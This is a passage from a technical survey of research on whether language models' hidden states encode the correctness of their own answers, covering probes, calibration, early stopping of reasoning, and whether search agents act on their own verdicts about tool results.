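The table gives ROC-AUC for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of R1. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains school competition problems, AIME is the harder competition used in earlier experiments, and KnowLogic contains logic puzzles.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2025 | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
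| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on one school mathematics problem set does almost as well on the other. Probes trained on mathematics score only 0.56 or 0.63 on the logic puzzles, but even a probe trained on those puzzles reaches only 0.67 on them, so part of the reason for the low scores is that correctness is hard to read on those puzzles. The probe trained on logic does better on mathematics than on logic.

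A probe that scores 0.84 still makes many errors. On MATH, this probe's accuracy, precision and recall imply that it accepts 88% of correct answers and roughly 40% of wrong ones, so it is useful but errs toward accepting answers.

Transfer also varied between models. For QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.55 on the easier GSM8K, barely above chance. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for three ordinary models, whose probes transferred between sets of factual questions but generally not to new kinds of task. A probe that found a general signal for "this is correct" should work on every task, so poor transfer suggests that each probe relies on cues particular to its subject. It may also mean that the training data was too narrow for the probe to find a general signal. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*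 (2026) cites work in which training on several datasets together improved transfer.

Calibration transferred less well than ranking. The MATH probe had a calibration error of 0.03 on MATH and 0.28 on AIME. One would expect this from a change in difficulty. About 77% of the intermediate answers in the MATH training data were right, compared with 35% in the AIME training data, so a probe trained mostly on right answers gives scores that are too high on harder problems, even if it ranks the answers reasonably well.

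Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, and found a much weaker signal on MATH. They suggest that training on long reasoning strengthens self-verification. But the ordinary model wrote one short solution per problem, so its probe trained on at most 1,000 examples, while the reasoning model's probe trained on 6,259 chunks. A fair comparison would use the same number for both. Weak signals are also not typical of ordinary models. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on eight such models, and the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.956 on new problems.

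### Before the answer appears

Zhang and colleagues then read the hidden states at earlier paragraphs of each chunk, before the model had written that chunk's answer. Accuracy was highest near the answer, at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk and 10 points lower halfway through.

These accuracies are less impressive than they look because about 70% of the test answers appear to have been correct. Always predicting "correct" would therefore be about as accurate as the probe was halfway through the chunk. But that strategy would not raise ROC-AUC, which also increased towards the end of the chunk, so the early states do contain some information.

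However, this information may be about an answer the model has already written rather than the next one. After the first chunk in a trace, the model has already written at least one answer, and Kang and colleagues found that it usually keeps that answer. At the start of the third chunk in the example above, a probe that recognised the existing 15 as correct would also be right about the next answer. Testing only chunks that introduce a new answer would separate prediction from recognition.

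### Stopping when the probe is confident

As a practical test, Zhang and colleagues used the probe to stop reasoning early. They had the 8-billion-parameter model work on MATH and scored each intermediate answer in turn. The first answer whose score passed a threshold became the final one.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stop | 88.6% | – |
| Stop at a score of 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
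| Stop at a score of 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

The 0.4-point difference is about two problems in 500. With a threshold of 0.8, the probe kept accuracy at 87.4%, while stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% for a similar number of tokens, so the probe did more than shorten everything equally.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, object that the test capped reasoning at 10,000 tokens. When they repeated the setup on AIME 2025 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version of R1, 56.7% of the traces ran past that limit. This is a good reason not to apply the 24% figure to hard competitions, but the cap matters less for MATH, where nearly all the traces finished.

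The saving shows that a program reading the hidden states can find a good stopping point before the model stops on its own. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model has information about correctness but does not use it efficiently. This inference goes slightly beyond the result, because the comparison does not include a stopping rule that uses only the text. The model may continue after a right answer because it learned from traces full of rechecks, and an outside reader might be able to tell just as well from the text of those rechecks that the answer has settled.

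### What the text already reveals

A hidden state at the end of a passage reflects the passage's length, style and completeness, all of which can be related to correctness. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how well such features predict correctness without access to the model. They had Qwen3 models write conclusions to logical arguments, then compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as length, format and completeness.

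For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ten features reached a ROC-AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818 when the researchers counted only fully correct conclusions as right. With more lenient marking, the figures were 0.970 and 0.837. Combining the two added nothing. This is because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are obviously wrong.

Careless labelling made the probes look better. Villuri and colleagues first used a keyword rule that marked a conclusion correct if it shared enough words with the reference. Longer answers tend to share more words, so a probe that reads only length can predict these labels whether or not they are accurate. Good transfer doesn't rule out this artefact, because such a probe can also predict the labels on new arguments. When two other language models judged the answers instead, the share marked correct fell from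 15.7% to 5.5%, and different predictors performed best.

This is a serious objection to the method, but it does not directly refute Zhang and colleagues. They labeled answers by comparing definite answers with a key, which leaves less room for the keyword problem, and a wrong number in a fluent solution is harder to spot than a fragment. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test, using Qwen3 reasoning models on hard mathematics. Its text classifier used eleven features, including how often the model checked or backtracked and where the final answer appeared. The classifier scored 0.78 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model, while the probe scored 0.81 for both.

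The probe's lead over the text features is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and adding its score to those features improved the prediction. So the hidden states contain something that the eleven features miss. But the lead fell short of the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand to require. A probe score of about 0.8 is poor evidence on its own that the hidden states contain a judgment of correctness, because a few features of the text predict correctness almost as well.

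The same study shows that a well-calibrated probe can miss the errors it would be most useful to catch. The researchers sampled many continuations from points along each wrong solution to find cases where one step had ruined an attempt that could still have succeeded. For the larger model, the probe gave 81% of these solutions a score of at least 0.5, in effect accepting them. Calibration is averaged over all solutions, most of which were right, so a probe can be well calibrated overall and still miss most errors of a given kind.

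### Hard problems or wrong answers

A probe can also score well by detecting which problems are hard. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen3-8B's hidden states just after it began reasoning about a MATH problem. ROC-AUC was already 0.84 after four tokens. The model has hardly begun a solution by then, so it has little to assess, although David interprets the result as early self-assessment.

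The data contained 750 easy problems, of which the model solved 85.1%, and 750 hard ones, of which it solved 32.1%. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how well a probe would do if it knew only which group a problem came from. Of the right answers, 72.6% are to easy problems, and of the wrong ones, 82.0% are to hard problems. A random right answer and a random wrong one come from the same group 35.5% of the time, and each such tie counts as half a success:

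0.726 × 0.820 + ½ × 0.355 ≈ 0.77

Distinguishing easy problems from hard ones is enough to score 0.77, without assessing the model's own work. When tested on each group separately, the probe scored 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, and finer differences in difficulty could explain part of those scores too.

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem rules out difficulty as an explanation for a probe's success, because difficulty is the same for both answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. In a small sample of 73 pairs, the probe read the hidden states before either answer had stated its result, and it gave the right answer a higher score 74% of the time. A baseline using the model's token probabilities and features of the question did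 so 52% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and, where a problem had both right and wrong solutions, compared the probe's scores for the two. Wrong solutions scored clearly worse on average in three of the four ordinary models they list. They did not in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version of R1, which Zhang and colleagues also used. Only 14 problems had mixed results for that model, so this is more a gap in the evidence than a negative finding.

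In another test, the probe picked one of 12 solutions to each problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, its picks were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice, 75% for a majority vote and 88% for a perfect chooser. For the 7B version, its picks were right 70% of the time, slightly below the 72% for a random choice. The 3B model's probe had a ROC-AUC above 0.95 across problems, but it beat random choice by only six points when choosing among solutions to the same problem. Pooled precision and the generation-verification gap differ in the same way.

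### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues also found a case where the model's output left out much of the information about correctness in its hidden states. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with a ROC-AUC of 0.96, on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

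Most of this information was also available without a probe. Before choosing a token, the model computes a score for each candidate, and the difference

m = score("YES") − score("NO")

determines its answer: "YES" if m is positive and "NO" if it is negative. A valid conclusion had a higher m than an invalid one 89% of the time, but m was positive for all 1,200. Villuri and colleagues replaced zero with a threshold fitted on other logical structures, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by moving the whole range of m down until zero fell in the middle of it.

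This supports the earlier threshold account of factual judgments. It also leaves little for the probe to add. The probe's lead over m was 0.076 in the smallest model and only 0.010 and 0.008 in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions. Evidence that a model represents more than its output shows should therefore come from comparing the probe with the model's output probabilities, not just with the word it writes.

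Villuri and colleagues checked how much of the signal came from the conclusion alone, since a sentence with a stray "not" can look odd whatever the premises are. Without the premises, the probe still reached 0.82. But on false conclusions made by swapping the roles of two things in the sentence, it reached 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so some of the signal depended on the argument.

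A puzzle about an ant on a grid removes this loophole. The model reads a list of moves and a proposed final position, and the position alone doesn't show whether it is correct. On paths of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.70 and m scored 0.59. On paths of four to six moves, which the model could not follow without writing out the steps, they scored 0.58 and 0.54. The probe found a clear signal only where the model could do at least part of the computation, as expected if the probe reads the result of that computation. The model being tested did not produce the conclusions or positions in any of these tests, so they concern verification in general and not a model's judgment of its own work.

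### Getting a model to state a verdict

Information in a hidden state may have no effect on the next word because nothing in the text prompts the model to give a verdict. Yao, Xia and colleagues encountered this problem while building a system to speed up large models, described in *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026). A small model, Qwen3-8B, drafts a complete answer, and the much larger Qwen3-235B checks it, keeps the part before the first error and rewrites the rest.

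To find that point, the large model has to judge the draft about every 40 tokens. Yao and colleagues considered reading a verdict from the hidden state that the model already computes at each token, but in the middle of a draft the model predicts the formatting tokens that come next in a chat, not "Correct" or "Incorrect". They therefore appended a short text that calls for a verdict, with one copy for each place to be judged, and restricted attention so that each copy could use only the draft up to its own place. One pass through the model then gave a separate verdict for every partial draft.

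Yao and colleagues conclude that the hidden state already had the right information and needed only the right prompt. Their method does not quite show this, because the added tokens pass through the entire model and can attend to the whole draft at every layer, so the model may compute the verdict only when it reaches them. A probe on the original hidden states could help test this. If it matched the prompted verdicts, the information was there beforehand, but if it did much worse, the prompt probably triggered further computation.

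The threshold mattered here too. Taking whichever verdict was likelier caught only 60–70% of the wrong drafts. The researchers instead computed

confidence = P("Correct") / [ P("Correct") + P("Incorrect") ]

and accepted a draft only if this was above 0.997, which caught nearly all of them.

They also report that the large model flagged many wrong drafts on questions it would itself have answered wrongly, and take this as a sign that judging is easier than answering. A latent solver would also flag many wrong drafts on such questions. If it solves a four-option question correctly 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, it picks any particular wrong option 23% of the time, so it rejects a wrong draft 77% of the time, usually because it has reached a different wrong answer.

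### Information that the model may not use

A model's behaviour may not depend on the information a probe detects. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly changed the result of an earlier step. Probes distinguished altered problems from unaltered ones with a ROC-AUC above 0.98. The same probes scored between 0.47 and 0.53, close to chance, when predicting whether the error would spoil a final answer that the model otherwise got right. The signal of the error in the hidden states was about equally strong whether or not the model recovered from it.

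To test directly whether a model uses the information a probe reads, experimenters push the hidden states along the probe's direction and observe what changes. Nwadike and colleagues trained a tiny 3-million-parameter model to solve CountDown puzzles while marking each point where it abandons an approach. Towards the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final expression would be right with a ROC-AUC of about 0.94. They then built "correctness" directions in three ways, including optimising the direction for right answers, and added them at many places in the model. None consistently improved the results. One of the better settings corrected five of 256 answers but made three right answers wrong.

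Yuan and colleagues had similar results with larger models and call the signal "diagnostic, not causal". In their most drastic test, they mixed hidden states from a right solution into a wrong one. With an equal mixture, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero because its output became incoherent. The test is therefore weak evidence about the correctness signal's role, since this damage may have hidden any effect of the signal.

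A more general reason not to read too much into these failures is that knowing a sum is wrong does not provide the right sum. If the model used a signal only for judging, steering that signal would change the model's verdicts but leave its answers about as good as before. A separate judging process would therefore lead us to expect that steering fails to improve answers. It is more relevant to measure how steering affects verdicts and the decisions based on them.

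In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with the option to abstain. They averaged the model's hidden states separately over 25 questions it had answered with high confidence and 25 it had answered with low confidence, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding the resulting direction made the model abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more often.

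So a model can act on something like confidence. But all 50 of those answers were correct, so the direction tracks confidence rather than correctness. The researchers defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so they chose the direction partly for its relation to the behaviour they then changed.

A probe's success is limited evidence about the model because the experimenter supplies the correctness labels and training finds whatever combination of hidden-state values best predicts them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts correctness with refusal. When a model refuses to answer, its hidden states must encode that decision somewhere. But whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and a model can answer questions without representing correctness. In that study, hidden states improved the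 prediction of refusal by 7.4 percentage points over a classifier that used the words of the prompt, but improved the prediction of correctness by about 3 points or less over the best prompt-based baseline.

A model's hidden states could predict whether its answer is correct even if the model cannot judge answers. The states might differ between familiar and unfamiliar calculations because the model computes the two differently, and a probe could learn that the familiar kind usually comes out right. The probe would then be judging the answer from by-products of the model's attempt to produce it. A high ROC-AUC alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model computes its own verdict.

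Researchers could test whether a model uses the direction that the probe reads for judging but not for generating by erasing that direction and measuring answers and verdicts separately. If verdicts on a fixed set of solutions got worse while newly written answers stayed as good, that would support a judging-specific role, which decoding alone cannot establish. In the closest result so far, Lee and colleagues steered the verdicts of their CountDown model, but they did not test whether its search for answers also changed.

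## Whether a model's judgment decides when it stops

A model implicitly judges its work when it decides to stop. A reasoning model that ends its reasoning accepts the answer it has, and an agent (a model that uses tools such as a search engine) that submits an answer gives up on finding a better one. In most of the agents that researchers have tested, the judgments a model gives when asked don't predict when it stops, although they would if the same judgments determined both.

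### Stopping as a choice of token

A language model stops in the same way as it does everything else, by drawing a token. During reasoning, one of the possible next tokens is a marker that closes the reasoning, and the model continues until it draws that marker. If the marker has a 2% probability at the end of each sentence, the model has a 36% chance of still reasoning after 50 sentences, however settled its answer is. An agent that has just read a search result chooses its next action in a similar way:

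p(stop) = the probability of "finish", given the search history

p(verdict) = the probability of "USELESS", given the same history and a question about the last result

These two probabilities need not match, just as a model's answers and verdicts need not. A reward for correct answers alone also does little to encourage stopping early, because it doesn't penalize extra tokens.

Even an ideal agent would sometimes appear to ignore its own verdict. Stopping pays when

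chance of being right now ≥ chance of being right after continuing − cost of continuing

An agent can sensibly judge a result useless and search again, because the next result may be better. It can also sensibly stop on an answer it thinks is wrong, if more work would not improve it. Whether a mismatch between verdict and action is a mistake therefore depends on whether continuing was likely to help.

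### Replaying an agent's searches

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a test in which they controlled whether continuing could help. Agents had up to eight actions to answer a question that required two facts, using a tool that searched ten paragraphs. In some runs the tool failed and returned paragraphs from unrelated questions, either permanently or only for the first few searches.

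To find out how an agent judged each result, the researchers gave the same model a copy of the agent's history up to that point and asked whether the last result was useful. The model answered in one word, which the agent never saw. For agents working unaided, the researchers mostly did this after the run, from the recorded history. The verdict and the decision to continue therefore came from the same weights and the same history, except that the question was added to get the verdict.

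Every model whose judgments were recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Four of them also called a paragraph with a needed fact useful 77–98% of the time when they first saw it, so they weren't simply calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B called such paragraphs useful only 57% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then measured whether the agents became readier to stop as failures accumulated. If h is the probability that an agent answers at a given decision point, the integration index is

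I = h(after 4 or 5 failures in a row) − h(after 1 or 2 failures in a row)

Qwen2.5-7B answered 34% of the time after one or two failures and 2% of the time after four or five, so its index is −0.32. Part of this fall may be a selection effect, because the runs in which it was likely to answer had already ended.

The index has a more serious flaw, which the researchers point out. When a tool fails from the start, the number of failures rises with time. An agent that always answers at its sixth action, whatever it has found, answers after five failures but never after four, and so scores 0.5. They therefore also compared decisions made at the same step:

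Δ = P(answer, if the agent judged every result useless) − P(answer, if it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful)

Δ is zero if an agent stops based only on how long it has run, and positive if it stops because it has received many useless results. The table gives both measures and the results when the tool failed throughout. The last column shows the effect of a rule, described below, that forces an answer.

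| Model | Answered after five useless verdicts | I | Δ | Correct, unaided | Correct, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 of 122 | −0.32 | −0.11 | 4.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 of 282 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 292 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 19 of 284 | 0.01 | −0.07 | 2.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 284 | 0.00 | – | 0.0% | 38.0% |
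| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 0.18 | – | 40.0% | 51.0% |

None of the four open models became more likely to stop as useless results accumulated. The negative values of Δ are weaker evidence of a fault than they appear, because an agent that has found something useful may reasonably stop and answer. In a statistical model that separates the effect of finding something useful from that of accumulating useless results, each further useless verdict lowered the chance of stopping by only 1 to 2 percentage points in the three smallest models.

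Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model whose decision to stop depended partly on the evidence. Its individual verdicts are missing for most runs, but a version of Δ based on actual tool failures was 0.12. Still, it used up all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the forcing rule took effect in a separate run.

### Forcing an answer

Under the rule, once the agent has judged five results in a row useless, the program that runs it removes the search actions, so the agent can only submit an answer. The researchers chose the threshold of five using a separate set of questions. Averaged over six conditions, including one in which the tool worked normally, the rule raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.7 points in five of the models. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 2.2 points on 100 questions, which could be due to chance.

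Stopping on their own verdicts would therefore have helped the models. In the three smallest, Zhang and colleagues compared answering immediately after the fifth "useless" verdict with continuing, as the agent actually did. Immediate answers were right 15–17% of the time. Continuing led to a right answer 0.5–6.5% of the time and took about 2.5 more searches.

This result depends on how the tool behaves. In that comparison, a tool that had failed five times never recovered. When the researchers tried a tool that recovered after exactly five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.0% to 19.7%, because it forced an answer just before the search began to work. The agents had no information about which kind of tool they were using, so continuing to search was not clearly a mistake. The original prompt also left out the limit of eight actions and the fact that an unanswered question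 counted as wrong.

Telling the agents about the limit changed when they stopped, but mostly did not change why. With the limit stated, when a tool was failing, the three smallest models gave more than half of their answers at the last action. When the limit doubled to 16 actions, their typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, with no gain in accuracy. Qwen3-32B shows how the integration index can mislead. Its index rose from 0.01 to 0.32 when the limit was stated, but Δ was 0.00, so it stopped earlier without responding more to the failures.

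A crude program that called a result useless when it shared few words with the question worked about as well as the model's own verdicts, so the rule's success doesn't show that those verdicts are especially valuable. Much of the benefit came from just making the agent answer, although the timing mattered somewhat: the rule scored 1 to 3 points higher than a version that used random "useless" signals at the same overall rate.

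### Reasoning after the answer stops changing

A reasoning model working alone has no search results to judge, but researchers can find out what it would answer at any point. They cut its reasoning short, add the closing marker and the start of an answer, and let it complete the rest. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give an example. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old Allen will be in ten years. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens. Its provisional answers were:

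| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The right answer is 109, so the second half of the reasoning didn't change the answer. The two 99s show why stopping is difficult. A rule that stopped when two answers in a row agreed would have stopped at 99, which is Allen's present age and the wrong answer.

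Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence of reasoning, on four kinds of task. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change | Share of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 555 | 36% |
| Numerical answers | 19.4% | 847 | 43% |
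| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 148 | 65% |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 647 | 41% |

The last two columns appear to cover only the cases where the answer changed at least once. If they also included cases where the answer never changed, in which all the reasoning came after the answer was fixed, the share for choosing a tool would be close to 100%. Datta and colleagues report an average of 760 tokens after the last change, which matches the data if brief changes of answer are ignored. If those changes are counted, the average across the four tasks is about 550 tokens.

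Answers did not consistently settle later on harder problems. On the 2026 AIME competition, 16% of the reasoning came after the answer last changed, compared with 46% on GPQA-Diamond and 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Only 5.2% of the answers on Humanity's Last Exam were right, so most of the answers that had stopped changing were wrong. An answer can therefore stop changing without the model having judged it correct. The model may have found nothing better, or it may repeat its first guess whenever someone interrupts it.

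The last change can also be identified only after the model has finished. On numerical problems, Qwen3-4B's provisional answer changed seven times on average, so an answer that had held for a few sentences might still change. Datta and colleagues describe the tokens after the last change as an upper bound on what an ideal stopping rule could save.

They then trained a probe to predict, from the hidden state after each sentence, whether the current answer would be the final one. On multiple-choice questions, stopping based on the probe saved 483 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while stopping at random saved 513 tokens and lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The hidden states therefore contain some information about whether the answer is settled. But random stopping is a weak baseline because it stops almost immediately on some questions.

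### Stopping signals against a fixed budget

A harder baseline is a fixed budget, which gives every question the same number of reasoning tokens. Dong and colleagues allowed each stopping rule to turn a right answer into a wrong one on at most 5% of all questions. Across 15 combinations of model and task, a fixed budget saved an average of 20.5% of the tokens.

Rules based on a single feature of the provisional answers mostly did worse than this. The features tested were the model's confidence, its entropy (a measure of uncertainty), a sudden rise in confidence, and agreement between successive answers. Even choosing among all four saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 cases. If a signal occasionally indicates high confidence in a wrong answer, the rule needs a very cautious threshold to stay below 5%, and so it stops few questions early.

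Combining several signals worked better on some tasks. One learned rule used eight features, including confidence, agreement and how often words like "wait" appeared in the reasoning. Another used only the model's hidden state. The table shows how many tokens each rule saved with Qwen3-8B.

| Stopping rule | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Same budget for every question | 13.7% | 31.1% |
| Learned from provisional answers | 25.2% | 26.0% |
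| Learned from hidden states | 14.1% | 18.9% |

The hidden-state rule was no better than a fixed budget on mathematics and much worse on general knowledge. Its classifier scored a safe stopping point above an unsafe one only 69% of the time on MATH-500 and 73% on MMLU-Pro. The probe in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* did better on mathematics, perhaps because it used the hidden state just after the model had written an answer, whereas this classifier used it at preset token counts. Dong and colleagues tested only a simple linear classifier on one layer of one model, and a better classifier might extract more information from the hidden state.

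They also found that correctness is often the wrong thing to predict. If a model would get a question wrong even with full reasoning, stopping early loses nothing. A rule trained to recognise correct answers keeps reasoning on such questions, while one trained to recognise when stopping is safe can stop. A model could therefore judge its answers perfectly and still stop at the wrong time. On MMLU-Pro with an 8-billion-parameter Llama version of R1, the safe-stopping rule saved 23.9% of the tokens and the correctness rule saved 7.6%, though the correctness rule did better in three of the 15 cases.

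Rules also transferred badly to new tasks. When Dong and colleagues set a rule's threshold on one task and used it on another, the loss exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases. A learned rule with a threshold set on grade-school problems lost 21.6% of the questions on MATH-500, mostly because harder problems need longer reasoning. Resetting the threshold with examples from the new task brought the average loss below 5% in every case.

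*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in an audit of ten published methods on five models and eight sets of problems. The methods read hidden states, provisional answers, or signs of confidence that take less computation and don't require a complete answer. No method was consistently best. On mathematics and science, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4% with full reasoning and 38.1% with none. A method based on confidence in short trial answers scored 77.3%, while two methods trained on hidden states scored 66.1% and 45.0%. The researchers retrained those two themselves, so the results may understate what the original versions can do. One of the two had the best efficiency score in the audit, on coding problems with a small Gemma model.

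When a rule with access to the correct answers stopped gpt-oss-20b at the first of 12 token budgets that produced a correct answer, the model scored 89.4%, higher than it did with full reasoning. Some of that advantage is luck, since 12 independent random guesses at a four-option question would include the right option 97% of the time, although successive answers from one model are far from independent.

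But models sometimes lose a right answer by continuing to reason. When one method stopped gpt-oss-20b on a right answer, methods that stopped the same reasoning later were wrong about 1% of the time on AIME and 13% on GPQA-Diamond. In a separate test with random stopping points, the average effect was small: accuracy fell between earlier and later stops by about 1.2 percentage points more than chance variation would explain.

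### A judgment that has no effect, or no judgment until asked

Two things could explain why models' verdicts don't control when they stop. The model may have already made the judgment without acting on it, or it may make the judgment only when prompted. In the second case, the model had not yet reached a verdict when it chose to search again.

There is good evidence that the search agents' judgment came first. They write a short thought before each action, and Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label the judgments in those thoughts. Without prompting, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B judged the last result at 96–99% of decision points. After five "useless" judgments in a row, they answered on 1 of 266, 1 of 287 and 16 of 252 questions, respectively. The verdicts were already in the text, so they could have influenced the next action. Qwen2.5-7B stated a judgment only 65% of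 the time, so the second explanation remains possible for some of its verdicts.

Making the verdicts more prominent did not help either. In another version of the test, the program wrote the agent's latest judgment and its running count of useless results into the history, then prompted it to weigh continuing against answering. Δ stayed negative in all three models tested. Writing the five-result rule into the prompt partly worked for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B, with Δ of 0.09 and 0.08, but not for the other two models. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length made it answer 97% of the questions when the tool was failing, up from 11%. However, it stopped just as readily when it had found something useful earlier, and it often answered before a tool that would have recovered could do so.

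The evidence is weaker for the most important judgment, whether answering now is better than continuing. Zhang and colleagues asked copies of the agents to estimate their chances of success if they answered now and if they continued. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance was higher for answering at 595 decision points, but the agent answered at only 32 of them. The copies made these estimates only because the researchers asked for them. The thoughts an agent writes unprompted are mostly about the result, and it can write that a result is useless without comparing its chances.

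Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models have settled on an answer before they are asked for one. Provisional answers appear only when someone ends the reasoning, and the learned rule that combined several features of these answers saved more on MATH-500 than the rule that read hidden states. This fits the idea that asking for an answer makes the model compute something new. Nguyen and colleagues found further support in a small sample of reasoning in which correctness kept switching. In about 40% of the switches they examined, the forced answer changed between right and wrong while the answer written in the reasoning stayed the same. A forced answer therefore does not reliably show what the model had concluded. However, the probe trained by Datta and colleagues used hidden states computed before any interruption to predict whether an answer was settled.

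Forcing a model's reasoning to end early doesn't always make the model stop reasoning, either. Nearly half of the answers Qwen3.5-4B gave afterward contained signs of further reasoning, such as "wait" or a new reasoning marker, while gpt-oss-20b's had almost none. Some uses of words like "wait" may not signal further reasoning, but the difference between the models is large.

A model's verdict can control when it stops if training has linked the two. The CountDown model writes a verdict on each attempt, and it kept searching when researchers disabled the attention heads it needed to recognise a solution. The search agents also write verdicts, but on individual results, and their training may not have linked five bad results to the decision to give up.

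Training a probe on an agent's hidden state just before it names its next action could separate the two explanations. If the probe could predict the agent's later estimate of whether to continue, the judgment was probably present before anyone asked for it. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction would then show whether the judgment affects the action. If the probability of "finish" rose, the judgment would influence stopping, though normally too weakly. If only the estimates changed, the model would be judging and stopping through different mechanisms.
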